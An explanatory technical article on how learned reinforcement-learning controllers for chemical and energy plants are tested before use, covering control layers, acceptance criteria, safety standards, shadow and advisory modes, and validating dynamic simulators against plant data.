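# Testing and commissioning learned controllers for industrial plants: simulators, digital twins, shadow mode and handover

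## What is tested before a learned controller may run a plant

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation rather than from rules or equations written by an engineer. Most of those built for industrial plants are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Before such a program may move valves in a chemical plant or a heating network, the plant's owner has to find out how it behaves in normal operation and when a pump fails. The tests borrow heavily from how engineers commission (check and start up) ordinary control systems, but they have to go further because a learned controller has no written list of intended responses to check it against.

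### One column and its valves

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. It is a tall vessel with a heater, called the reboiler, at the bottom. Vapour rises from the boiling liquid, and the substance that boils more easily collects towards the top, where a condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, runs back down the column. The liquid that boils less easily gathers at the bottom and leaves through a pipe with a valve.

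More steam boils off more liquid, which lowers the liquid level at the bottom of the column and raises the energy bill. With too little steam, some of the lighter substance leaves through the bottom pipe. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes this trade-off on a butadiene column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials, where swings in the level can spoil the product.

Suppose a sensor measures the level at 53% of its range, and the operator has entered a target, or setpoint, of 50%. The controller compares the two numbers and opens the valve in the bottom pipe a little further. The level falls, the sensor sends a new reading, and the controller repeats the calculation. Sending the result back to the controller is called feedback. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, calls a system that works this way closed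 loop. In an open loop, the settings stay where someone set them, whatever the process does. In manual mode, people do all the controlling.

The standard controller for a single loop is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It acts on the present error, the error that has built up over time, and the speed at which the error is changing:

valve opening = b + K × (e + S/Tᵢ + T_d × r)

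Here e is the gap between setpoint and measurement, S is that gap added up over time, r is its rate of change, and b is the valve's normal position. An engineer chooses K, Tᵢ and T_d. If K is 2, with its sign set so that a high level opens the valve, a gap of three points immediately opens the valve by six points, and the correction then grows while the gap persists. Someone who knows these few numbers can calculate by hand how the controller will respond to any reading.

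A real column has several such loops. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that deal with faults in chemical processes, lists a typical set. Reflux controls the temperature at the top, steam the temperature at the bottom, and cooling water the pressure, while the two product streams control the levels in the reflux drum and the reboiler. The loops disturb one another, sometimes badly. Engineers measure this with the relative gain, which is a valve's effect on its own measurement when the other loop is off, divided by its effect when the other loop is on. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) gives a value of about 36 for the two purity loops of Column A, a standard simulated column with 40 stages. This means that switching on one loop cuts the other valve's effect to about a thirty-sixth. A controller that moves both valves with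 knowledge of the whole column is clearly attractive here.

### The layers of control

The PID loops normally run inside a distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main computer control system, which also handles alarms and the operators' screens. Many plants also have model predictive control (MPC) above the loops. An MPC program uses a model of the process to predict its behaviour over the next period, searches for the series of moves that gives the best result within the limits, carries out the start of that series, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes the usual hierarchy, with an economic optimiser at the top, MPC below it, and PID loops that receive their setpoints from the MPC and move the valves.

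Operators watch all of this, change setpoints, answer alarms and can take a loop into manual mode. A separate safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and shutdown valves, serves only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. On the example column, it might cut off the steam at a certain pressure, whatever the DCS was commanding. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept this equipment physically apart from the control system. Some newer designs let the two communicate, but the same safety standard, IEC 61511, still applies.

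The shutdown system limits the harm a bad learned controller can do, but each shutdown stops production and puts the plant through a restart. So the owner needs to know how often the new controller would cause a shutdown, and that no action or failure of the controller can prevent the shutdown system from working.

### Valve positions or setpoints

A learned controller can move the valves directly. On the example column, one program would read the level, the temperatures and the feed flow and move the steam valve and the bottom valve together. Yokogawa reports this kind of direct control for the two valves at ENEOS Materials, which operators had previously moved by hand. Direct control gives the program the most freedom, but the program must also do everything the old loop did. The tests have to cover all of those functions, including ones that are easy to overlook, such as handling a valve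 that is already fully open.

The alternative is supervisory control, in which the program writes setpoints or on-off commands and the existing loops carry them out. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. An RL program there chose every 180 seconds how to run two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. Local controllers still handled the pumps, the valves and the basic temperature control. If the temperature of a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based control took over until the tank recovered. Engineers call such a return to the earlier controller, or to the operator, a fallback.

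Bad setpoints can still do harm when the existing control loops stay in place. Rosenthal let a large language model write purity setpoints for the simulated Column A every five minutes, with MPC and fixed level control underneath. Compared with MPC alone, the accumulated error was well under half as large when the column had to reach a new target away from its normal conditions, but about ten times larger when it only had to hold steady against disturbances. These figures come from one simulated column and mostly from one language model, so the ratios won't carry over to other plants. They do show that a learned controller should be tested together with the loops it commands.

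The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) mentions mixed arrangements, such as one RL program above another, or RL that only chooses the gains of a PID controller. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) favour the setpoint layer for processes that engineers understand well, and see a stronger case for learning the control itself where good models are lacking. Controllers for those processes are harder to test, because there is no good model from which to build a simulator.

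### How training produces a controller

RL needs four elements, which Bloor and colleagues describe in process terms. The state is the information the program has about the plant, for example the level, the temperatures and the feed flow. The action is what the program may change, here the two valves. The cost is a number that measures how bad the last step was (many authors use a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed). The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training searches for a policy that keeps the total cost low.

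For the column, the cost of one step could be

c = (level error)² + w × steam used

The weight w determines how much level error the program will accept to save steam. If w is 1, saving ten units of steam offsets a level error of just over three points, and the program will make that trade whenever it can, even if the plant's owner would not have agreed to it.

Training usually takes place on a dynamic simulator, a program that computes how the plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows change over time. The learning program starts out with more or less arbitrary moves. It reads the simulated state and picks a valve movement, and the simulator returns the state a few minutes later along with the cost. Many methods keep an estimate Q of the total future cost of making a given move in a given state. After each step they shift this estimate towards

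c + γ × (the lowest Q among the moves available in the new state)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant costs count for less than near ones. Repeated many times, this passes the blame backwards. If extra steam now leads to a low level in twenty minutes, the cost of the low level gradually shows up in the estimate for the extra steam. The program also has to try moves that look poor, in case they turn out well, and that is a good reason to keep it off a real column at this stage.

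This procedure does not rule out dangerous states. Engineers can add a penalty for high pressure, or use methods that cap the expected amount of violation. Bloor and colleagues point out that a cap on the average still permits individual violations, while process plants generally need their limits to hold at every moment.

Some developers train the program on plant records instead. Those records contain only the moves that operators and existing controllers made. The program has to extrapolate the cost of any other move, and if its estimate is too low, training will steer it towards moves that nobody has tried.

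### Why reading the program settles so little

The finished controller is typically a neural network, stored as a long list of numbers with a short piece of code that multiplies and adds them. The code would look much the same for an unrelated task such as playing chess. In Darmstadt, the RL program kept the heat store permanently active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit, although no one had written rules telling it to do so. Lademann and colleagues attributed this behaviour to missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and the discounting of later rewards, but they could offer that explanation only after watching the controller run. The controller fell short of the supply temperature by 0.9 K in simulation and 3.5 K on the real network, compared with 1.1 K in both for the old rules. The exact gap is uncertain because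 the real trial lasted only three days and starting conditions differed between controllers, but neither the code nor the simulation had revealed it beforehand.

Mathematical proof is an alternative to inspecting a controller or testing it. Verification software computes bounds on a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once, so it can cover cases that tests miss. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such tool, argues that safety-critical uses need guarantees that testing alone cannot give, and reports that graphics processors have made the calculations much faster.

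There are two difficulties with proving that a control loop is stable. The first is the size of the problem. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) cites the result that deciding stability is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, which means that no known method settles every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Particular cases can be far easier, but Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, still describe exact methods as hard to scale to large systems and deeper networks. Column A alone has 82 state variables. The second difficulty is that the proof applies to a model of the plant and fails wherever the model is wrong, which even unlimited computing power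 would not fix.

Engineers have to test a new controller because old plant data usually can't show how well it would have done where it would have acted differently from the old one. The basic statistical method for estimating this weights each recorded outcome by how likely the new controller was to make the same moves, relative to the old one. Most industrial controllers always give the same response to the same readings. If a new controller of that kind would have moved a valve differently, the weight is zero and the record drops out, as Bloor and colleagues explain.

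### The usual order of tests

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, recommends introducing a controller in stages: tests on scenarios not used in training, stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin (a model kept up to date with data from one particular asset), running beside the existing controller without acting on the plant, a limited release, and full use. Process plants add formal acceptance tests of the control equipment and a period in which operators act on the controller's recommendations. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS Materials tested its controller in a simulator, put it through engineering review, and had operators enter the recommended values before letting it control the plant directly.

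Testing starts in simulation, which can create conditions that nobody would create on purpose in a working column. The simplest trials resemble those for ordinary loops. In *OperAItor*, the researchers changed each setpoint after 5 minutes, restored it after 125, and checked that all eight loops moved the right way and settled without triggering a protective shutdown. A learned controller also needs to be tested on a great many upsets.

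Tests of the control system follow and add evidence about the real software, signals and connections. A factory acceptance test (FAT), usually held at the vendor's premises, shows that the automation system meets its specification. A site acceptance test (SAT) shows that it is correctly installed at the plant. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024), the international standard for both tests, explicitly excludes advanced process control, its term for techniques that go beyond single loops, including MPC. A learned controller that coordinates two valves would seem to be excluded too. A plant can therefore pass its FAT and SAT under this standard without anyone having examined the learned controller's decisions, so the owner has to specify that examination separately.

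In shadow mode, the controller receives live plant data and computes actions that nobody carries out. This tests it with real noise, drifting sensors and missing signals. Shadow mode cannot show how the plant would have responded to the controller's actions, because the operators or the existing control system are still running the plant.

In advisory mode the controller recommends an action and an operator decides whether to enter it. This step adds the operators' judgement and shows for the first time how the real plant responds to the controller's choices. The meaning of the term varies, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by it. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), for example, uses "advisor mode" for a replay beside records of past production, with no live plant and no operator taking the advice.

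In closed-loop mode, the controller's actions go to the plant without a person approving each one. Owners normally limit this mode at first, perhaps to day shifts, small valve movements and a narrow operating envelope, meaning the range of plant conditions in which the controller may act. Limited closed loop is the first test on the plant in which the controller must continuously respond to the results of its own decisions, with no person filtering them. Full closed loop widens the envelope to everything the owner intends the controller to handle, and adds slow changes that a short trial misses, such as summer weather, a fouled heat exchanger or a different feedstock.

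## Writing the acceptance criteria before testing starts

Each of these stages ends with a decision on whether the controller may go further. If a trial saves 8% of the steam but the column level varies more than before, people who have spent a year building the controller will find it easy to call that a success. Agreeing on the acceptance criteria before the first test guards against this. The criteria are a short document that sets out what the controller may adjust, the conditions in which it may act, its limits, the fallback, the baseline controller it has to beat, and the results that would end the project.

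### How much the controller may move

The document starts by listing which valves or setpoints the controller may change, over what range, and how fast. Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) set narrow limits in *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*. They trained an RL controller on a simplified simulator of an offshore platform that compresses natural gas and separates out carbon dioxide. The controller could change only five setpoints, one flow and four pressures, by a capped amount at each step. The researchers did not change the shutdown logic or the anti-surge loops, which recirculate gas when the flow through a compressor is low enough that it might reverse and damage the machine.

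They then simulated a sudden rise of 20 kg/s in the incoming gas. The RL program's accumulated error was about 54% lower than with fixed setpoints, and within 4–5% of an MPC program that needed some 55 times as much computing time. But even without sensor noise or worn equipment in the simulation, the RL program broke the compressors' temperature limits 80–90% more often than the MPC program did, and the violations added up to about 40% more. The temperature limits existed only as penalties in the reward, so the program could break them to reduce errors elsewhere. A team that had set only a target for tracking error would have accepted this controller, but would have rejected it if they had also required no more temperature violations than under MPC.

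The criteria need an absolute range for each output as well as a cap on each move, because small moves in the same direction add up. An output that rises half a point a minute will rise 30 points in an hour.

### Hard and soft limits

Some limits must always hold, while others can be broken briefly. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that had to separate the two. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane let an RL program run the chillers at two sites, with 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. The software could guarantee the limits on actions because it discarded any forbidden action before sending it. It could only predict whether a water temperature would stay below 45 °F for the next 15 minutes, since that also depended on the weather and the demand for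 cooling. The sites tolerated small violations of the measurement limits, but the team found it very hard to get anyone to quantify how much a violation mattered.

On the distillation column, too, a few lines of ordinary code in the DCS can keep a valve between 20% and 70% open, whatever the learned controller outputs, but no such code can keep the liquid level between two values. The team can only choose the level at which the fallback takes over from the learned controller, far enough from the shutdown limit for the fallback to work. A soft limit also needs a permitted duration, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the controller has broken it.

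The criteria also have to specify the sensor and unit for each limit. At one of the cooling sites, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe, so a chiller setpoint of 47 °F satisfied a 45 °F limit in the pipe. Luo and colleagues also found sensors whose units differed from those in the written limits.

### Getting the limits from plant staff

Luo and colleagues report that the facility managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but could not list all such situations in advance. Nobody had asked them to before. The first lists contained mistakes, and some of the limits left the control program with no permitted actions.

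This can easily happen on the column. One operator says the steam valve must be at least 45% open when the feed is above 90% of its design flow, because otherwise some of the lighter substance leaves at the bottom. Another wants it no more than 40% open when the cooling water is warmer than 30 °C, because the pressure climbs. Both rules are sensible, but on a hot afternoon at full feed no valve position satisfies both.

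At the cooling sites, the engineers discovered such conflicts when the program produced no action. They found other overly tight limits by comparing the program with the old rule-based control, which several times took actions the program was not allowed to take. Some measurement limits were so tight that both controllers violated them. Engineers from the companies worked through these cases together and loosened the limits.

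A plant could find many of these problems earlier by checking the written limits against a year of its records. If no valve position would have satisfied every rule in a given hour, the rules conflict. If good operators broke a rule, that suggests a bad rule or a bad habit. But the records won't reveal a missing rule for a situation that never came up, so some limits will still change during testing. To stop the team from loosening a limit just because the controller keeps failing it, someone outside the team should approve each change, and earlier tests of that limit should no longer count.

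The fallback has to cover the case where the program has no permitted action. At the cooling sites, control automatically went back to the old rules in that case, or when the program violated a limit by more than the tolerated amount. Google's team and Trane could each switch the program off at any time, but only a person on Trane's side could switch it back on.

### Why the controller gets no safety credit

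The safety standard IEC 61511 requires engineers to assess the hazards and then decide which layers of protection will reduce each risk. A layer gets safety credit when the risk calculation relies on it to work. In this analysis, engineers treat a learned controller outside the safety system as a possible cause of hazardous events. They usually give it no credit, so the plant has to be safe enough even if the controller makes the worst moves its authority allows.

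The controller can still weaken the safety case by triggering the shutdown system too often. Suppose that, in the analysis, the column pressure reaches the shutdown limit once in ten years and the shutdown fails one time in a hundred. Dangerous overpressure then occurs about once in 1,000 years. If the new controller drives the pressure to the limit every year, dangerous overpressure occurs about once in 100 years, even with the same shutdown system. The criteria should therefore cap the number of shutdowns the controller may cause.

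Safety credit for a learned controller would be hard to justify in any case. The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that the plant rarely needs, even SIL 1 allows at most one failure in every ten demands, and showing statistically that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, rule out SIL 2 and above for machine learning. They leave SIL 1 open in principle, but their own example of a program that optimises plant operation has no SIL, because other systems keep the plant safe. Relying on the controller in the risk calculation would also mean reopening the safety case after every retraining.

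Control Global quotes Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials as saying that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier". That rule is weaker than giving the controller no credit, because it would allow the calculation to count the controller as one barrier among several.

### The Japanese guideline

The guideline, from the economy ministry (METI), the fire agency and the labour ministry, also offers a method for deriving the criteria. It adapts the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, a guide for all industries from AIST, a national research institute. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent its notice of the revision (2021) to local fire authorities as advice, so the method is not a legal requirement.

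The Liaison Council starts from quality in use, which is what the plant's staff need from the whole system, such as operation that never exceeds the equipment's safe limits. The team then derives external quality, which is what the learned component must do to meet those needs, such as keeping its outputs within a safe range. Internal quality concerns how developers build and maintain the component. Its eight headings include the coverage of the training data and the model's stability on unseen inputs.

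Each external demand concerns either performance or risk avoidance. For each risk-avoidance demand, the team uses a table, shown here in simplified form, to assign an AI safety level (AISL) of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The highest level, 1, requires a safety integrity level (SIL) assessment, a formal analysis under the safety standards.

| Worst result of a wrong output | Output goes straight to the plant | A person confirms each output | Output is only information for a person |
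|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | SIL assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or damage of ¥10 million or more | SIL assessment | SIL assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below ¥10 million | SIL assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Independent shutdown equipment can move a case to a lower row. A separate, continuous check that overrides bad outputs reduces 0.2 to 0.1.

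Suppose a wrong move on the column could cause a few million yen of damage to a pump. While operators treat the controller's output as information, the level is 0.1. Once the controller moves the valves itself, the team needs a SIL assessment. If that assessment gives the controller no safety function, the level becomes 0.2, and the required internal quality rises from Level 1 to Level 2. For example, developers record the causes of the main quality risks at Level 1, but must complete a reasonably full engineering analysis of them at Level 2. Criteria that were enough for advisory mode may therefore be too weak for closed-loop mode.

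The ministries published seven worked cases, most on corrosion or fault detection, in the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). Two concern plant operation. In the first, from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, the program's output goes straight to the plant. The program has to keep its outputs in a safe range and detect when the plant has left the conditions it was trained on, with a limit on how often it fails to do so. It also has to bring alarms caused by disturbances close to zero and keep the combined monetary value of production and energy efficiency above a set level.

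The second case, from Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, covers an RL program that advises the operators of a distillation column, who decide whether to follow it. The requirements are safe and stable outputs and better energy efficiency than before. The developers trained the program on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real equipment. This is very probably the butadiene column described earlier, since ENEOS Materials took over that part of JSR. The controller there now moves the valves itself, and according to the table that change would call for a new assessment.

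The summaries of both cases describe the thresholds only in phrases like "a certain level", so they help a team decide what form its criteria should take, but hardly help it decide how strict to make them. Insiders also helped write the guideline, as Yokogawa reports that one of its own managers and a manager from the column's owner sat on the committee that drew it up. The guideline covers only wrong judgements by the learned component and leaves hardware faults, cyber security and operating procedures to other documents.

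### The baseline and the reasons to stop

For performance, the Liaison Council distinguishes mandatory targets (level 2), best-effort targets (level 1) and projects that are still looking for a suitable measure (level 0). A level 0 project has no performance target to miss, so it shouldn't lead straight to a trial on the plant. The council lets teams set exact figures after a pilot study, which is reasonable because nobody knows at the outset what is achievable. The figures still need to be final before the acceptance tests begin.

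Most targets compare the controller with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. The University of Tokyo's *AI Guidance in Plant Operation* (2022) is a case study of a system that is supposed to show operators its advice only when the advice scores higher than veteran operators. Veterans are a demanding baseline, but the score seems to come from the learning system's own evaluation function, and any flaw in that function would favour the program. At the cooling sites, engineers tuned the old rules before the comparison, which made those rules harder to beat. The criteria should name the exact version of the baseline and the performance measures.

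Control Global reports that the team at ENEOS Materials trained its model further whenever the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. Without a limit on the number of rounds, a team can keep training and testing until a version passes by luck.

### An example for the column

The numbers below are illustrative, except for the soft limit of five points either side of the target level, which Yokogawa reports for the real column.

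| Item | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Steam valve 30–60% open, bottom valve 20–70% open, nothing else |
| Speed | One move a minute, at most 1 point per valve |
| Operating envelope | Feed at 70–105% of design flow; the two level sensors within 2 points of each other; no start-up or shutdown |
| Hard limits | Valve ranges and speeds, enforced by the DCS; the controller loses control if the level leaves 30–70% (the shutdown system acts at 15% and 85%) |
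| Soft limit | Level 45–55%; at most 30 minutes outside at a time and 2% of running hours in total |
| Fallback | Triggers: a hard limit, leaving the envelope, 2 minutes without a measurement, no permitted move, or the operator's command. The PID loop takes over the bottom valve, the steam valve holds its position and an alarm sounds. Only an operator may restart the controller |
| Safety credit | None |
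| Baseline | The existing PID level loop, retuned before the trial, with experienced operators setting the steam |
| Pass | At least 5% less steam per tonne than the baseline, product within specification, no more time outside the soft limit than the baseline |
| Stop | A forbidden output reaches a valve; the controller causes a second shutdown; the steam saving is still below 5% after two rounds of retraining |
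| Changes | The plant manager and a safety engineer from outside the project approve them; earlier tests of the changed item no longer count |

The team should also check that the rows are compatible. Suppose the feed rises suddenly, so that the bottom valve has to open 15 points further, and each point of shortfall raises the level by 0.1 points a minute. At 1 point a minute, the valve takes 15 minutes to open that far. The average shortfall is 7.5 points, so the level rises by 7.5 × 15 × 0.1, or about 11 points, from 50% to 61%. If the valve keeps opening at that speed to bring the level down, the column is outside the soft limit for about 22 minutes, which is within the 30 minutes allowed.

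A cautious engineer might prefer to limit the valve to a third of a point a minute. The valve would then need 45 minutes to catch up, and without intervention the level would rise by about 34 points, to 84%. The fallback would take over from the controller at 70%, but if the fallback failed, the column would come within about a point of a shutdown.

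## Building a dynamic simulator and checking it against the plant

A few lines of arithmetic were enough to estimate that the column level would rise about 11 points while the bottom valve caught up. A dynamic simulator does this kind of arithmetic for every vessel and pipe, second by second, for as many simulated disturbances as the team wants to try. If its equations are wrong, training will produce a controller suited to the simulator rather than the real plant, and the controller will still pass the simulated tests.

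### A tank with a 5% flow error

Most process simulators start from balances: whatever flows into a vessel and doesn't flow out stays there. For a liquid of constant density in an upright tank, this gives

A × dh/dt = F_in − F_out

where A is the tank's cross-section, h the level, dh/dt the speed at which the level changes, and F_in and F_out the flows. Take a tank of 10 m² with 2 m³/min flowing in and the same amount flowing out, so that the level stands still. Now let the simulator's inflow be 5% too high, perhaps because someone trusted a flow meter that reads high. The surplus of 0.1 m³/min, spread over 10 m², raises the simulated level by 1 cm a minute, or 60 cm an hour. Anyone who compares it with the real level will notice.

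Turning on a level controller in the simulator makes the mistake almost disappear from the simulated level. If the controller increases the outflow by 0.05 m³/min for each centimetre above the setpoint, the level stops rising after 2 cm, and the integral part of a PID controller then removes those 2 cm as well. The simulated level now matches the plant's, so comparing levels won't reveal that the simulated outflow is 5% too high and the outlet valve is too far open. A learned controller trained to move that valve would learn the wrong position for every inflow, and it may have no integral action to correct the mistake on the plant.

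Engineers therefore need to check a simulator with its loops open as well as closed. The open-loop check exposes errors in flows, valves and volumes that feedback would mask. The closed-loop check shows whether the process and its controllers together overshoot, oscillate and settle as they do on the plant. The closed-loop check matters most for a learned controller that writes setpoints and leaves the existing loops running. Open-loop runs should be short for a vessel like this one, because a 1% meter error moves the level 12 cm in an hour.

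### Three kinds of simulator

*First-principles* models, also called white-box models, are built from balances, thermodynamics and known reaction rates. They have few adjustable parameters and extrapolate well beyond the data, as Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) point out in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*. They also take a lot of process knowledge to build and maintain, and they can be wrong wherever that knowledge is incomplete, often in the reaction kinetics. If an equation has the wrong form, there may be no parameter values that make the model's best operating point match the plant's.

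Some developers do without a simulator because of the cost. The heating controller in *From Data to Valves* (2026) learns on the device from the building's data, within fixed safety limits. This approach is easier to accept for room heating than for a butadiene column, where control errors are more dangerous.

*Black-box* models learn the plant's behaviour from its records. They need little process knowledge, but nothing forces them to conserve mass, and they quickly become less accurate outside the range of the data. They can also be wrong within that range if the records are misleading. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats a classic example from distillation. More reflux makes the top product purer, but a purity controller adds reflux when purity falls. High reflux therefore goes with low purity in the records, and a model fitted to them can wrongly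 predict that adding reflux lowers purity.

Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) found a similar reversal while preparing *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, a set of building data and simulators. When they varied the heating and cooling fed to their models, a standard neural network for time series predicted that more cooling would warm the room. They don't trace the cause, but feedback in the records is a plausible explanation, because cooling runs hardest when rooms are hot.

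*Hybrid*, or grey-box, models keep the balances and fit the unknown parts to data. According to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dynamic Process Operations* (2024), a well-designed hybrid needs less data than a black box and extrapolates further. It can still fail in a way that ordinary validation misses.

Dake and colleagues showed this on a simulated vinyl acetate plant, used in place of a real one so that they knew its most profitable settings. They made 200 runs with random changes to feeds, recycles and temperature, and held back 30% for validation. The hybrid model had exact balances and a neural network for the two reaction rates, while the black-box model learned the whole reactor. On the held-back runs, the hybrid model's errors were about 2% of the mean concentrations and the black-box model's were about 5%. For each model, 20 copies trained from different random starts made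 nearly the same predictions.

An optimiser then searched each model for its most profitable settings, and the researchers applied those settings to the simulated plant. The worst hybrid lost just over 30% of the attainable profit and the worst black box more than 50%. The training data covered the whole range of the search, so the models were not extrapolating. Profit at the optimum was only 7.4% of revenue, so a 30% loss of profit is about 2% of revenue, which fairly small errors in large flows can cause. A model with the correct form of rate equation, fitted to roughly 0.25% of the data with 1% noise added, lost only 1.3% of the attainable profit.

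The hybrids had predicted the concentrations well despite having the wrong reaction rates, much as the tank had the right level despite the wrong outflow. The experiment used an optimiser, not RL, and covered only steady operation. But RL also searches a model for high scores, and it will tend to find the places where the model overestimates them.

### What "high fidelity" has to include

A controller receives information about the process only through sensors and acts on it only through valves, so a simulator for testing it should model both, as well as the detailed chemistry that people often mean by "high fidelity". The textbook *Advanced Control Unleashed* describes how engineers turn a steady-state design model into a dynamic one by adding volumes, pump curves and pressure drops, and then the details of the equipment, control valves and measurements.

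The simulator needs to model how valves stick. In the example criteria, the learned controller may move each of the column's valves by at most one point a minute. If the steam valve stays still until the signal has changed by two points and then jumps, the first move has no effect and the second moves the valve by the full two points. A controller trained on a valve that responds perfectly may keep increasing the steam signal and then overshoot. The simulator also needs to include the valve's travel time and how its flow per point changes between nearly closed and nearly open.

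Temperature sensors often sit in metal pockets that delay their readings, and laboratory results can arrive hours after the sample. A simulator without measurement noise does not discourage a program from moving a valve every time a reading changes slightly. Plant archives are a poor guide to noise because many have compressed their data, dropping small changes to save space. Siang and colleagues warn that older data may still have this problem after a plant has turned compression off.

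Transport delays vary with flow. A change in composition takes 5 minutes to travel through a 10 m³ pipe at 2 m³/min, and about 7 minutes at 70% of that flow. A fixed delay measured at full load will therefore be too short at the low end of the operating range.

The simulator also needs the existing control logic, including its filters, output limits and interlocks. This can be hard to get. Lademann and colleagues, who worked on the Darmstadt heating network, report that manufacturers often don't make the details of local controllers available.

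All this detail takes computing time. Goldfeder and colleagues estimate that training a controller for 500,000 steps in under three days leaves about half a second for each step. They chose to model heat flow on a coarse grid, and one technician set up the model for a two-storey office building in under three hours. Fitting its parameters then took seven days on 200 processors.

### The validation procedure

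The team should write down how much error it will accept before it sees any results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Simulator FAQs* describe the principle as setting criteria, taking data, comparing the two and acting on the deviations. They list narrow test scope and weak fidelity criteria among the main problems.

Simulators for training nuclear operators have their own standard, currently ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018). An early draft, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (Elliott, 1980), required critical values to agree with the plant within 2% and others within 10%. Changes had to have the right direction and size, and the simulator had to raise an alarm or trip if and only if the plant would.

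The draft also limited drift to 2% in 60 minutes at steady full power, but automatic control was on during this test, so the tank's level would pass despite the 5% flow error. The flow itself would fail the 2% limit on critical values if it was one of them. These tolerances were also set for training people, and an RL program that runs for hundreds of thousands of steps can find and exploit a flaw that no trainee would notice.

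When preparing plant data, Siang and colleagues advise checking that the measured flows and energies balance, that clocks agree, and that it is clear which loops were in automatic at the time. Before fitting the model, the team should set aside some data from different conditions, such as another season or feed rate, because a random sample from the same week mostly repeats the data used for fitting.

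An engineer can check the simulator with a **step test**. With the loop in manual and the operators' agreement, the engineer moves one valve by a small amount and records the response. On the tank, cutting the outflow by 0.1 m³/min for five minutes should raise the level by 5 cm. If the simulator gives 4 cm, its model of the valve or the tank is wrong. In most other loops the measurement settles at a new value, and the engineer compares the delay, speed and size of the change. Steps in both directions reveal a sticking valve, and steps at low and high load show whether the response changes. Normal operating data can't always replace these tests. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) explains that feedback can make it impossible to separate parameters that an open-loop test would determine uniquely.

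To replay past operation, the engineer starts the simulator from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded inputs and lets it run without correction. Two such runs are useful. In the first, the simulator receives the recorded valve positions, so its control loops are open. In the second, it receives the recorded setpoints, and its own controllers set the valve positions. The engineer then compares these positions, along with the levels and temperatures, with those recorded at the plant.

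Goldfeder and colleagues fitted their office simulator to two days in July 2023, then replayed the third day. Over those 24 hours the simulated temperatures were off by 0.56 °C on average, against 1.62 °C before fitting. That is a good result for such a lightweight model, but a test on another July day doesn't show how it would perform in winter. The errors also followed a pattern. After 24 hours the simulated building was too cold around the edge and, at least on the first floor, too warm in the middle. It had also responded too weakly to the daily cycle.

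**Error should be measured over the length of the plant's response.** In the worked example, the level took 15 minutes to peak and spent about 22 minutes outside its soft limit, so the simulator has to be accurate over at least that long. The column's controller moves once a minute, but the error one minute ahead is a poor measure because simply predicting that the level will stay the same also scores well over one minute. Totals over several days are a poor measure too, because they can hide short-term errors. The Darmstadt model's energy totals were within 5–6% over two days, which shows little about its accuracy between decisions three minutes apart.

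The engineer **checks the direction of each response** by raising and lowering each input in turn and making sure each output moves the right way. *A Statistical Method for Benchmarking Nuclear Reactor Plant Models* (2024) quotes this requirement from the 2009 edition of the nuclear standard, which applies it to malfunctions as well as normal changes. The test is weak, but it would have caught the network that predicted rooms would warm up when cooled.

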